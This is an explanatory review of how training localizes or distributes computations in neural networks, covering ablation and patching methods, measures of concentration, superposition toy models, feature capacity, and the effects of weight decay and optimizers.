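# Which computations training localizes in a neural network and which it distributes

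## What does it mean for a computation to be localized or distributed?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on an example, measures the error (the loss), adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Nobody specifies what each part of the network should do, but after training, different parts do different things. Some of the network's abilities depend on a handful of neurons and disappear when an experimenter switches those neurons off, while others depend on thousands of neurons that each contribute a little, so switching off any one of them changes the ability very little.

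A *function* is anything measurable that a network has learned to do, such as recalling one fact or solving arithmetic problems. A *component* is a part of the network that an experimenter can switch off separately. A function is *localized* if few components perform it and *distributed* if many do.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to remove an ability from a model or find where it is located. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that if each task had its own neurons, one could turn a general model into a narrow one simply by removing the neurons for the unwanted tasks. In the networks they trained, the tasks usually weren't separated so cleanly. How localized a computation is may depend on how often it is needed for the training data, how the data are structured, the training rule and the design of the network, among other things.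 Testing any of these requires a way to measure localization, and the result depends a good deal on what one counts.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term *residual stream* for this vector as it passes through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing itself but carries information between layers.

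Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can copy information from the stream of an earlier word. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output, so an experimenter can switch off one head and leave the others running. The other main part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear activation function, in the simplest case the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Some models also group their neurons into *experts* and run only a few experts on each token.

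The usual unit for describing what components represent is the *feature*, a property of the input such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations (the values that a layer's units take on a given input). The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". A feature's direction can align with a single neuron or combine several, even all of them.

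A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because an active feature makes the features it overlaps with look slightly active too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension, one pushing the value up and the other pushing it down. A pair of ReLUs recovers both correctly unless they occur together. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, they occur together in one input out of ten thousand. How much a network uses superposition depends on the importance and sparsity of the features.

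A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, since a network that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons also occur in networks with enough neurons, whenever the feature directions are at right angles to each other but tilted relative to the neurons. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not show that a network has more features than neurons. For this reason, Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition based on the feature directions rather than the responses of single neurons.

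### Grandmother cells, and two questions in one

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described two ways to represent entities in connectionism, the school that modelled the mind with networks of simple units. A local representation gives each entity its own unit, while a distributed one represents each entity as a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. They favoured distributed representations partly because they generalize without extra machinery. For example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do, because the two animals' patterns overlap. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, made a version of this idea a founding hypothesis of the approach. In contrast, Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, argued from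 highly selective neurons in the brain that dedicated cells for familiar words, faces and objects remain plausible. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, later looked for such units in small artificial networks. They counted a neuron as selective only if its activations for one category did not overlap with its activations for anything else. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden layer (the neurons between input and output) met this criterion, so ordinary training does produce local codes, but only in a minority of neurons.

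Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied to Bowers that people were conflating how many units become active for a given thing with how unrelated the things are that one unit responds to. It is easy to make the same mistake when the evidence comes from switching components off, because how few components carry a function is a separate question from whether those components do anything else. Two functions are *entangled* if they depend on the same components, so that removing one function damages the other. Some functions depend on few components and others on many, and either kind may or may not be entangled with other functions.

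The textbook case of a localized computation is a single component with a single job. The interactive activation model, a 1981 network for recognizing words, has one unit per word. Removing the unit for *time* leaves the other words' units in place, but Plaut and McClelland note that the model then no longer recognizes *time* as a word.

The two features in one dimension are just as localized, but removing one also removes the other. For example, if a single unit's activation rises for French and falls for dogs, switching off the unit removes both features.

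Many components can also share one job and do nothing else. Gale and colleagues produced something close to this with dropout, a training technique that disables a random portion of the neurons at each step. With 90% dropout their networks had on average about 74 selective units for only ten categories, against about 18 with no dropout, which suggests several duplicates per category. (They measured what the units responded to. They did not switch them off, so how much work each duplicate does is unknown.)

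An example of many components with many jobs comes from Michaud and colleagues, who tried to cut Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, down to a model of Python code. They removed the components that seemed to matter least for Python, then retrained briefly. Removing components at random worked about as well. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, sparing them should have worked better than random removal. They caution that their scoring method may have failed to find such a set.

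Someone who wants to delete an ability without damaging others needs to know both how many components it depends on and what else those components do. Even if there are only a few, removing them will damage other abilities if the model also uses them for much of its grammar.

### Switching parts off and counting

The basic experiment is *ablation*, which means switching off a component and measuring what the network can no longer do. Michaud and colleagues define a component's ablation score as the absolute change in average loss on a task when the component is removed. For large models, where running every ablation would take too much computation, they estimate the score by multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the component's weights by the change that would bring that weight to zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, the estimates correlated only moderately with the true scores.

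Switching off a component also requires choosing a value to replace its output. One option is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Suppose a neuron's output is always near 5, whatever the input. It carries almost no information, yet setting it to zero gives later layers a value that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage makes the neuron look important. Researchers therefore also use the component's average output (mean ablation), its output on a different input (resample ablation), or whichever constant raises the loss least (optimal ablation).

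A single score doesn't show how damage builds up, so researchers also rank the components, remove more and more of them, and plot performance against the number removed. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) did this with attention heads in two models that handle both images and text, removing the most important heads first, on four tasks. The damage levelled off after about 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is fairly localized, since models of this size have heads in the high hundreds or more. Removing the most important components first shows how few it takes to break a function. Researchers can instead start with the least important to find how much of the network the function can do without.

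It is often handy to have one number in place of a curve. Divide each component's effect by the total, so that the shares p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. The *effective number of components* is then

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If four components have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares sum to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and 1/0.52 is about 1.9. The function is therefore as concentrated as if it were split equally among slightly fewer than two components. Ten components with equal shares give 1/(10 × 0.01) = 10. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses it, under the name "participation ratio", to measure how many directions a set of text embeddings spreads across.

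Squaring favours big shares, and this can mislead. The main alternative is entropy, which gives small shares more weight. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare two things across a model's layers: how much fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changed attention, and how much each layer matters causally by a gradient-based estimate. The causal effect sat in far fewer layers than the change did. To put entropy on the same scale as the effective number, raise 2 to the power of the entropy in bits:

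| Shares of the effect | Effective number, from squares | Effective number, from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| ten shares of 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| one share of 0.5 and 500 shares of 0.001 | 4.0 | 45 |

In the bottom row, half the effect comes from one component and half from a long tail of 500, and neither 4 nor 45 describes that split very well. With a tail like this, it is better to look at the whole curve.

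### Necessary and sufficient

Shares only make sense if the effects of removing components roughly add up, and they don't when components are redundant. If either of two heads can supply the right answer alone, removing just one changes nothing. Both heads then score zero and the effective number is zero divided by zero, even though removing both destroys the function.

Ablation tests whether a component is *necessary* for a behaviour. To test whether a set of components is *sufficient*, researchers switch off everything else and check whether the behaviour survives, as *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did with a model of protein sequences. Activation patching is a related but less disruptive method. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. If the output flips, that component's signal was enough to flip it.

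Patching and ablation measure different things, though people often report them side by side as if they were equivalent. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block model, that the two results depend on different quantities and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. The paper constructs a case with several redundant components, where patching in any one of them flips the output but removing any one moves the output only halfway. A researcher could therefore conclude that each component is decisive from patching alone, or that each is dispensable from ablation alone.

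*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues for a stricter standard, under which the components a researcher names should be both necessary and sufficient, and removing them should do selective harm. The paper criticizes earlier research that claimed to have found a "language network" inside language models by picking out neurons according to differences in their activity. Setting those neurons to zero did hurt performance on language tasks, but nobody had checked whether it hurt other tasks just as much. The neurons may just have been outliers whose removal would disrupt the model on any task.

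### Neurons, directions and the size of the part

All of this assumes that the components are the right things to count. A two-neuron example, which Shi and colleagues draw as a rotation, shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose neuron 1 holds the value of feature A and neuron 2 holds the value of feature B. Switching off neuron 1 destroys A and leaves B unchanged, so the effective number of neurons for A is 1. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, neuron 1 holds (A − B)/√2 and neuron 2 holds (A + B)/√2. The next layer can recover A by adding the two values and dividing by √2, and B by subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2, so the network's output is unchanged. But on an input where only A is present, losing either neuron now halves the recovered value of A and gives B a nonzero value. The two neurons have equal shares, so the effective number for A is 2. The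 rotation has distributed A across both neurons and entangled it with B.

One direction still carries A. It now points halfway between the two neurons, and deleting it removes A but leaves B intact. With 4,000 neurons, a feature can lie along the single direction that weights them all equally, and its effective number of neurons is then 4,000.

The choice of coordinates is arbitrary in some parts of a network but not in others. Elhage and colleagues show that one could rotate all the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the weights that connect to them, and get a model with identical behaviour, so counting coordinates there means little. Inside an MLP layer, the activation function works on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change what the layer computes. The neurons are therefore a *privileged basis*, and *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly reserves the word "neuron" for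 such cases. The number of neurons that a function needs is a property of the network, not of the coordinates we chose to describe it. Showing that a function has a direction is a weaker result than it sounds, because anything a later layer computes as a weighted sum of activations automatically corresponds to one direction.

How localized a function appears also depends on the size of the components being counted. If a function depends equally on 4,000 neurons in the same layer, its effective number is 4,000 counted in neurons and 1 counted in layers. Hinton and colleagues made this point in 1986 in response to the objection that the brain plainly localizes its functions. They answered that different modules handle different kinds of thing and the distributed patterns are inside the modules, which makes the scheme "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In a transformer, a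 finding of "30 components" might refer to 30 neurons or to 30 attention heads, each of which works with 64 or 128 dimensions of its own. Those are very different claims about how concentrated a function is.

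## How do importance and sparsity decide which features get a dimension of their own?

If a layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, training must leave some features out or let some of them overlap. The outcome is hard to study in a trained language model because nobody has a full list of the model's features. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a network small enough to inspect completely and trained it on synthetic data in which they set every feature's importance and frequency.

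### The toy model

The input is a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, one for each feature. Each feature is independently absent (zero) with a fixed probability, called the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active with probability p = 1 − sparsity, so "sparse" and "rare" mean the same thing in this model.

The network compresses these n numbers into a smaller number m and then tries to reconstruct them:

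h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional hidden space, and a column of zeros means that the network ignores the feature. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies the ReLU. The loss is the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance Iᵢ:

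L = average over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance stands in for how much a real task depends on a feature. For example, a detector for floppy ears would have high importance in an image classifier that mostly has to tell dog breeds apart.

Without the ReLU, the best network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, however rarely the features are active. In a linear network, two overlapping directions cause an error whenever either feature is active, and representing an extra feature is never worth that error.

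With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one example, a network with two dimensions has five features of decreasing importance. When the features are dense, the two most important ones get directions at right angles, and the network doesn't represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two pairs of opposite directions, and the fifth still isn't represented. At 90%, all five are represented, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger example with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones do so only at higher sparsity.

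A feature can therefore get its own dimension, share one, or be absent. To map these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They held the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often each feature was active, from always to one time in a hundred. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They call the resulting map a phase diagram, after the diagrams that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. The borders between the outcomes are sharp. The second feature gets the dimension if it is much more important than the first, and nothing if it is much less important. In between, the two features share the dimension, over a range of importance that widens as the features become sparser.

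With three features and two dimensions, another possibility is that two features share one dimension, which leaves the other dimension for the third. What happens to a feature depends on the other features as well as on its own importance and frequency.

### Two features and one dimension

The two-feature case is simple enough to work out by hand if we leave out the bias and allow only the weights 0, 1 and −1. Each feature is active with probability p. When active, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its mean square is 1/3.

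Suppose feature 1 gets the dimension, so W = (1, 0) and h = x₁. The network reconstructs x₁ perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2. It makes an error of x₂ whenever feature 2 is active, and the expected cost is

p·I₂/3

Now suppose that the features share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so W = (1, −1) and h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct, because the ReLU removes the negative value that would otherwise appear for the other feature. If both are active, they partly cancel. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected cost is

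p²(I₁ + I₂)/6

Pointing both features the same way, with weights (1, 1), would be worse than either, since every active feature would then produce a false reading for the other one. So the choice is between the two costs above, and sharing is cheaper when

p < 2·I₂/(I₁ + I₂)

| Importance of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Sharing is cheaper when p is below |
|---|---|
| equal | 1 (always) |
| one third | 0.5 |
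| one tenth | 0.18 |
| one hundredth | 0.02 |

In the row for one tenth, with I₁ = 1, ignoring feature 2 gives a loss of 0.017 and sharing gives 0.046 if the features are active half the time. If they are active one time in twenty, ignoring feature 2 gives 0.0017 and sharing gives 0.0005. Most of the loss from sharing comes from errors on feature 1, so an unimportant feature gets a share only if collisions are rare. At p = 0.01, the formula gives a lower loss for sharing until one feature is 199 times as important as the other.

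This also explains the sharp borders. As p falls past the threshold, the two loss curves cross, so the best weight for feature 2 jumps from 0 to −1 even though the lowest achievable loss changes continuously.

The exact thresholds depend on the set-up. Shi and colleagues work through the same case with features that are either fully on or fully off. When both features are on, they cancel completely and the network loses both. Sharing therefore causes more error, and two equally important features should share a dimension only if p is below 1/2.

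The full model also has a bias, so it can output an ignored feature's average value instead of zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a formula for how much this reduces the loss. With the uniform values used here, the loss from ignoring feature 2 becomes I₂(p/3 − p²/4). If the loss from sharing is unchanged, the threshold for a feature one tenth as important falls from 0.18 to 0.16.

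Restricting the weights to 0 and ±1 also leaves out the "confused feature" regime, which Tom McGrath found by calculation in the version without a bias (cited by Shi and colleagues). When both features are frequent and important, their weights can settle near 0.7 with the same sign. The network then outputs roughly the average of the two values for both features, so its outputs don't distinguish them. For two features of importance 1, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss from giving them opposite directions once p is above 4/7.

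### Rarity lowers the gain and the cost

These variants shift the borders, but in all of them, when features are rare, the loss from ignoring a feature is proportional to p and the loss from sharing a dimension is proportional to p². If both features become ten times rarer, the gain from representing the second one falls by a factor of ten, but the loss from sharing falls by a factor of a hundred, so rarity favors sharing a dimension over leaving a feature out.

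Guo and colleagues use this to show that sharing some dimensions always lowers the loss when features are rare, independent and equally important. They start with a network that gives m features a dimension each and ignores the rest. They then add one of the ignored features, pointing it in the opposite direction to a feature the network already represents. This lowers the loss by an amount of order p and raises it by an amount of order p², so the loss falls overall when p is small.

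The derivation above used the same p for both features. Suppose instead that they are active with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Ignoring feature 2 gives a loss of p₂·I₂/3, and sharing gives a loss of p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6. The p₂ cancels, so sharing gives the lower loss when p₁ < 2·I₂/(I₁ + I₂). In this tiny network, whether to ignore feature 2 therefore depends on the two importances and on how often feature 1 is active, but not on how rare feature 2 is.

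In larger networks, how often a feature occurs can affect whether it is represented, for two reasons. First, if either of two equally important features could take the direction opposite feature 1, the loss is lower when the more frequent one gets it. Second, crowding creates an error that opposite pairs avoid. When feature directions form a pentagon, neighbouring directions point partly the same way, so an active feature produces a small positive reading for its neighbours, which the ReLU doesn't remove. A negative bias can cancel some of this, but it also weakens the true signal. A feature gets these false readings whenever its neighbours are active, however rare it is itself, so for a very rare feature they can outweigh the benefit of representing it.

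Elhage and colleagues studied networks that represent five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was active 5% of the time, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. As one feature became more frequent, the other directions moved away from it, and as it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, its vector collapsed to zero and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions.

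Guo and colleagues studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features. In one set of experiments, the features were also equally frequent, with about 50 active on a typical input. Narrow networks still split them into two groups, one whose directions had substantial length and one whose directions had almost zero length. Guo and colleagues counted the represented features by applying the formula for the effective number of components to the squared lengths of the directions. The count always exceeded the number of dimensions, and it rose smoothly with width until every feature was represented. So a single feature may appear or vanish abruptly while the total changes gradually. The width needed to represent every feature grew roughly as E·log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active.

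In the next experiment, some features were more frequent than others. The networks represented the most frequent features first and the rarest last, and the frequent ones took up more of the available dimensions. Importance was equal throughout, so frequency alone produced this order.

### Capacity as a budget

Sharing comes in degrees. A feature in a pentagon has less room than one in an opposite pair. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the *capacity* of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

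Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. If Wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, only the term for i remains and the capacity is 1. If the only other feature points exactly the opposite way and has the same length, the capacity is 1/2. For three features spread evenly in a plane, each has capacity 2/3, and for five in a pentagon, each has 2/5. An ignored feature has capacity 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

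Capacity measures how much a feature overlaps with others, so it is closer to a measure of entanglement than of localization. Rotating all the feature directions together can spread each feature over many more neurons without changing its capacity.

Scherlis and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing limited capacity among features. A feature's marginal benefit is the reduction in loss from giving it slightly more capacity. If feature A has a higher marginal benefit than feature B, moving a little capacity from B to A lowers the loss. At the optimum no such move helps, so all features with a fraction of a dimension have the same marginal benefit. A feature's marginal benefit can be higher than this only if it already has a full dimension, and lower only if it has no capacity.

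Whether features share a dimension then depends on how quickly the marginal benefit of capacity falls. In the two-feature case with equal importance, giving feature 2 half a dimension cuts its own error from p/3 to p²/6, a fraction p/2 of what it was. At p = 0.05, the first half of a dimension removes 97.5% of the error and the second half removes the remaining 2.5%. Giving one such feature a whole dimension while another has none would therefore waste capacity. At p = 1, each half removes 50%, so this reason to share disappears. If the marginal benefit rose with capacity, it would be best to give some features a full dimension and the others none.

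To get an exact solution, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and vᵢ plays the part of importance. Sparsity enters through the *kurtosis* k, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value when its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. For k above 3, the best allocation is

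Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Here λ is the importance at which a feature earns a full dimension, and its value is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. If a feature is active 5% of the time and then uniformly distributed on both sides of zero, k is 36. A feature with half the importance λ gets 0.47 of a dimension, and one with less than about 0.06λ gets nothing. As k falls towards 3, the range of importances that lead to sharing shrinks to nothing. At 3 or below, the most important features get a dimension each and the others are dropped. For features of this kind, k is above 3 whenever they are active less than 60% of the time.

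This model holds the variance of every feature at 1, so a rarer feature takes larger values when it occurs. That removes the first effect of rarity, which is to reduce the gain from representing the feature. It's a good model of why sparsity leads to features sharing dimensions, but it explains little about why rare features get dropped.

In both toy models, dense features go abruptly from no dimension to a full one as their importance rises, while sparse features pass through a stage of sharing a dimension. The models differ in some details. In the quadratic model with six features and three neurons, a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the other five always gets its own dimension. In Elhage and colleagues' model, with the same numbers of features and dimensions, a feature can share a dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

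The two models also differ in how features share dimensions, which affects whether those features can be localized. The model of Elhage and colleagues tends to form small groups of features that overlap only with each other. For example, two features that point in opposite directions share one dimension, so a suitable rotation could put both on a single neuron. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and they spread over many neurons under any rotation. So when dimensions are scarce, entangled features can be either localized or distributed.

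### From dimensions to neurons

The hidden layer of the basic toy model has no activation function, so nothing ties a feature's direction to a neuron. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes its neurons a privileged basis. It had ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss:

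| How often each feature is active | What the neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | one feature per neuron |
| 20–50% | three neurons have one feature each; two neurons share three features |
| about 15% | two neurons have one feature each; three neurons share five features |
| about 12% | one neuron has a single feature; four neurons share six features |
| 5–8% | all five neurons share eight features |
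| 4% or less | each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

Of the toy models, this one bears most directly on localization. Frequent features used one neuron each, and very rare ones used two neurons that also served other features. But even the rarest features used only a few neurons, and a network with five neurons can't show whether that number would keep growing in a larger one. The hidden ReLU also doesn't help with this task. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network uses it to keep the neurons positive, where a ReLU has no effect.

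The basic model has a more serious omission, which is computation. It only has to store values and return them, while a layer in a language model has to produce new features for later layers to use, which can require much more width. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about tasks that combine pairs of on/off features. A layer can store the results in a width that grows with the logarithm of the number of results. But if each weight has limited precision, a network of fixed depth that can be set up to compute any task in the family needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of that number.

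The choice of loss matters more for computation too. In an experiment by Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, which the same survey reviews, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. Trained on squared error, it handled half the inputs and dropped the rest. When they instead trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes one large error more heavily than many small ones, the network spread its error across all the inputs. Each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. Sparse inputs and a shortage of neurons were evidently not enough to make inputs share neurons in this experiment.

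The toy model's features are also independent. The loss from sharing a dimension depends on how often two features occur together, which equals p² only if they are independent. Features that never occur together can share a dimension without adding to the loss. If two features always occur together, sharing adds p(I₁ + I₂)/6 to the loss, at least as much as dropping the less important one would. The loss also omits weight decay, and adding it changes the allocation.

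### Evidence from trained networks

The predictions about total loss have had the most support. The toy model predicts that if a network represents all its features in superposition, its loss falls in inverse proportion to its width. Shi and colleagues report that Yizhou Liu and colleagues fitted this relationship to open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The comparison treated every token as a feature and examined overlap only in the final step, which turns activations into next-token predictions, so it shows little about the intermediate layers.

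Guo and colleagues cite a study by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka as evidence that models drop features. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow language models to imitate a larger one. Models below a critical width levelled off at a higher loss than the larger model's, and this width followed the same E·log(n/E) rule. Sarkar and Deka attribute the remaining loss to features that the narrow models had discarded.

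Overlap should also make a network easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input, since many slight overlaps can add up to a large false reading. In the original toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic classification task in which attacks stopped working once the network had as many dimensions as classes, with all 1,000 attempts failing. The evidence is weaker for image models trained on real pictures, where it consists of correlations between the pattern of successful attacks and the pattern of overlap.

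Nobody has tested the allocation rule for individual features this directly. Shi and colleagues found no study that had counted the recoverable features in a layer of a trained network and shown that they outnumber its dimensions. Such a count needs an independent list of the features, and testing the allocation rule would also require knowing their importance and frequency. Polysemantic neurons don't show that features outnumber dimensions, because they also occur in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Victor Lecomte and colleagues studied such networks and found that the random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training kept them there. It is unknown how much of the mixing in real models comes from the starting weights and how much from having too few neurons.

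It is also unknown whether features would stop sharing dimensions in a wide enough network. That depends on how quickly features fall off in importance and frequency. If there are many rare but slightly useful features, the network may use extra width to represent more of them rather than to give each existing feature its own dimension.

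## What do weight decay and the optimizer change?

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each training step. A feature's direction therefore fades unless the training data keep strengthening it, which happens less often for rare features. Some optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) put rare features at a further disadvantage, and some give individual coordinates a special role that the network's architecture doesn't give them.

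### Decay removes rare features

The effect of decay is easy to calculate for a toy-model feature that has a dimension to itself. Suppose it is active with probability p, has a mean square of c when active, and has a direction of squared length s. The network uses the same direction to write the feature and to read it back, so it recovers s times the true value, and the expected error is pc(1 − s)². If we treat weight decay as a penalty of λs added to the loss, the total is lowest at

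s = 1 − λ/(2pc)

or at zero if this is negative. With c = 4/3 and λ = 0.01, a feature active in 10% of inputs keeps 96% of its squared length, one active in 0.5% keeps 25%, and one active in 0.2% disappears. No other feature is competing for the dimension here. Decay alone removes the rare feature.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied what happens when features also compete. In their version of the toy model, all features are equally important, but feature i occurs with probability proportional to 1/i^α. When a feature occurs, it takes a random value between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active per input. With 1,000 features and α = 1, the most common feature occurs in about 13% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.013%.

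At each training step, besides the usual gradient update, they changed each feature's direction Wᵢ by

−ηγWᵢ if γ ≥ 0

−ηγWᵢ(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1) if γ < 0

where η is the learning rate, γ is the strength of the decay and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. The upper line is ordinary weight decay. The lower one pulls every direction towards length 1, so short vectors grow and long ones shrink. It keeps even the rarest features from vanishing.

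They trained networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, with γ between −1 and 1 and α between 0 and 2. The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so they counted a feature as represented if its length was above 1/2:

φ = (number of features with ‖Wᵢ‖ > 1/2) / (number of features)

With strong decay, φ was roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. A network with 100 dimensions kept about 100 of the 1,000 features, largely the most frequent ones, and their directions barely overlapped. As γ fell, φ rose smoothly, and at negative values of γ nearly all the features shared the 100 dimensions. This happened whether feature frequency fell quickly or slowly with rank.

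The networks with clean directions dropped the rarest features and had higher losses than the networks that kept every feature. With α = 1, the 900 rarest features account for 31% of all feature occurrences, and a network that drops them gets all of those wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the total frequency of the dropped features predicted the loss well. Too much weight decay also removed features that the network had room for. With γ near 1 and α above 1, networks could represent fewer features than they had dimensions.

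The surviving features have clean directions because the network has discarded the features that would have interfered with them. This isn't localization, because a function the network never learned isn't localized anywhere, and each clean direction can still spread over all 100 neurons.

Without weight decay, networks keep rare features, but these tend to overlap more with other features. In the networks that kept every feature, the number with small overlaps was about half the square of the number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions, that is about 50 of the 1,000 features, and the rarer ones had larger overlaps.

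Weight decay can also increase overlap if features are related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to record which of 10,000 words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. Words that occur together can benefit from sharing directions, because "December" is evidence for "Christmas". Sharing also needs smaller weights. Giving every word a direction of length 1 makes the squared weights add up to about 10,000, while using only the shared patterns makes them add up to the number of dimensions. With 800 dimensions, the words clustered by meaning weakly without decay and clearly with it. In the ideal low-weight solution, the average squared length would be 800/10,000, or 0.08, so a typical direction would be only about 0.3 long. Most words would then fall below the threshold of 1/2 and be counted as missing, even though the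 network could reconstruct them. The choice between a clean direction and no direction therefore depends on the features being independent.

### What happens in language models

Liu and colleagues also looked for dropped tokens in their open language models, from four families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output table has one row of weights per token, and none of the models had a row of length zero, although they have far more tokens than dimensions. As width increased, the overlaps between rows shrank roughly as they did in the toy networks that kept everything. So the models seem to represent all their tokens in superposition without any rule that pulls lengths towards 1. One possible reason is that the loss function also penalizes giving an unlikely token too much probability, which makes that token's row useful. Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to reduce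 superposition in language models, but they did not test this.

A row can be long even if the model has learned little about its token, which makes row length weaker evidence of learning. Under Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, a decaying weight that receives mostly random updates settles at a typical size of √(η/2λ), where λ is now the decay setting. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, found that the rows of frequent tokens in the input tables of small networks came within 5% of this size when decay applied to them. At the settings of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an open model, the formula gives 0.045, and a row of 2,048 such weights has a length of about 2.

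Weight decay need not apply to the whole model. OLMo 2 exempts the input embedding table but not the output table, so a single decay setting doesn't describe what happens to every feature.

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, tested whether weight decay hurts rare tokens. They trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews with different amounts of decay. Raising decay from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss from 0.051 to 0.068. When they weighted every token in the vocabulary equally, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. The ordinary average misses most of this damage because frequent tokens dominate it. But equally weighted accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%, so the models became less confident about rare tokens while still predicting them almost as accurately. The models had also nearly memorized a small dataset.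 At the common setting of 0.1, the equally weighted loss was 0.070, only slightly higher than without decay.

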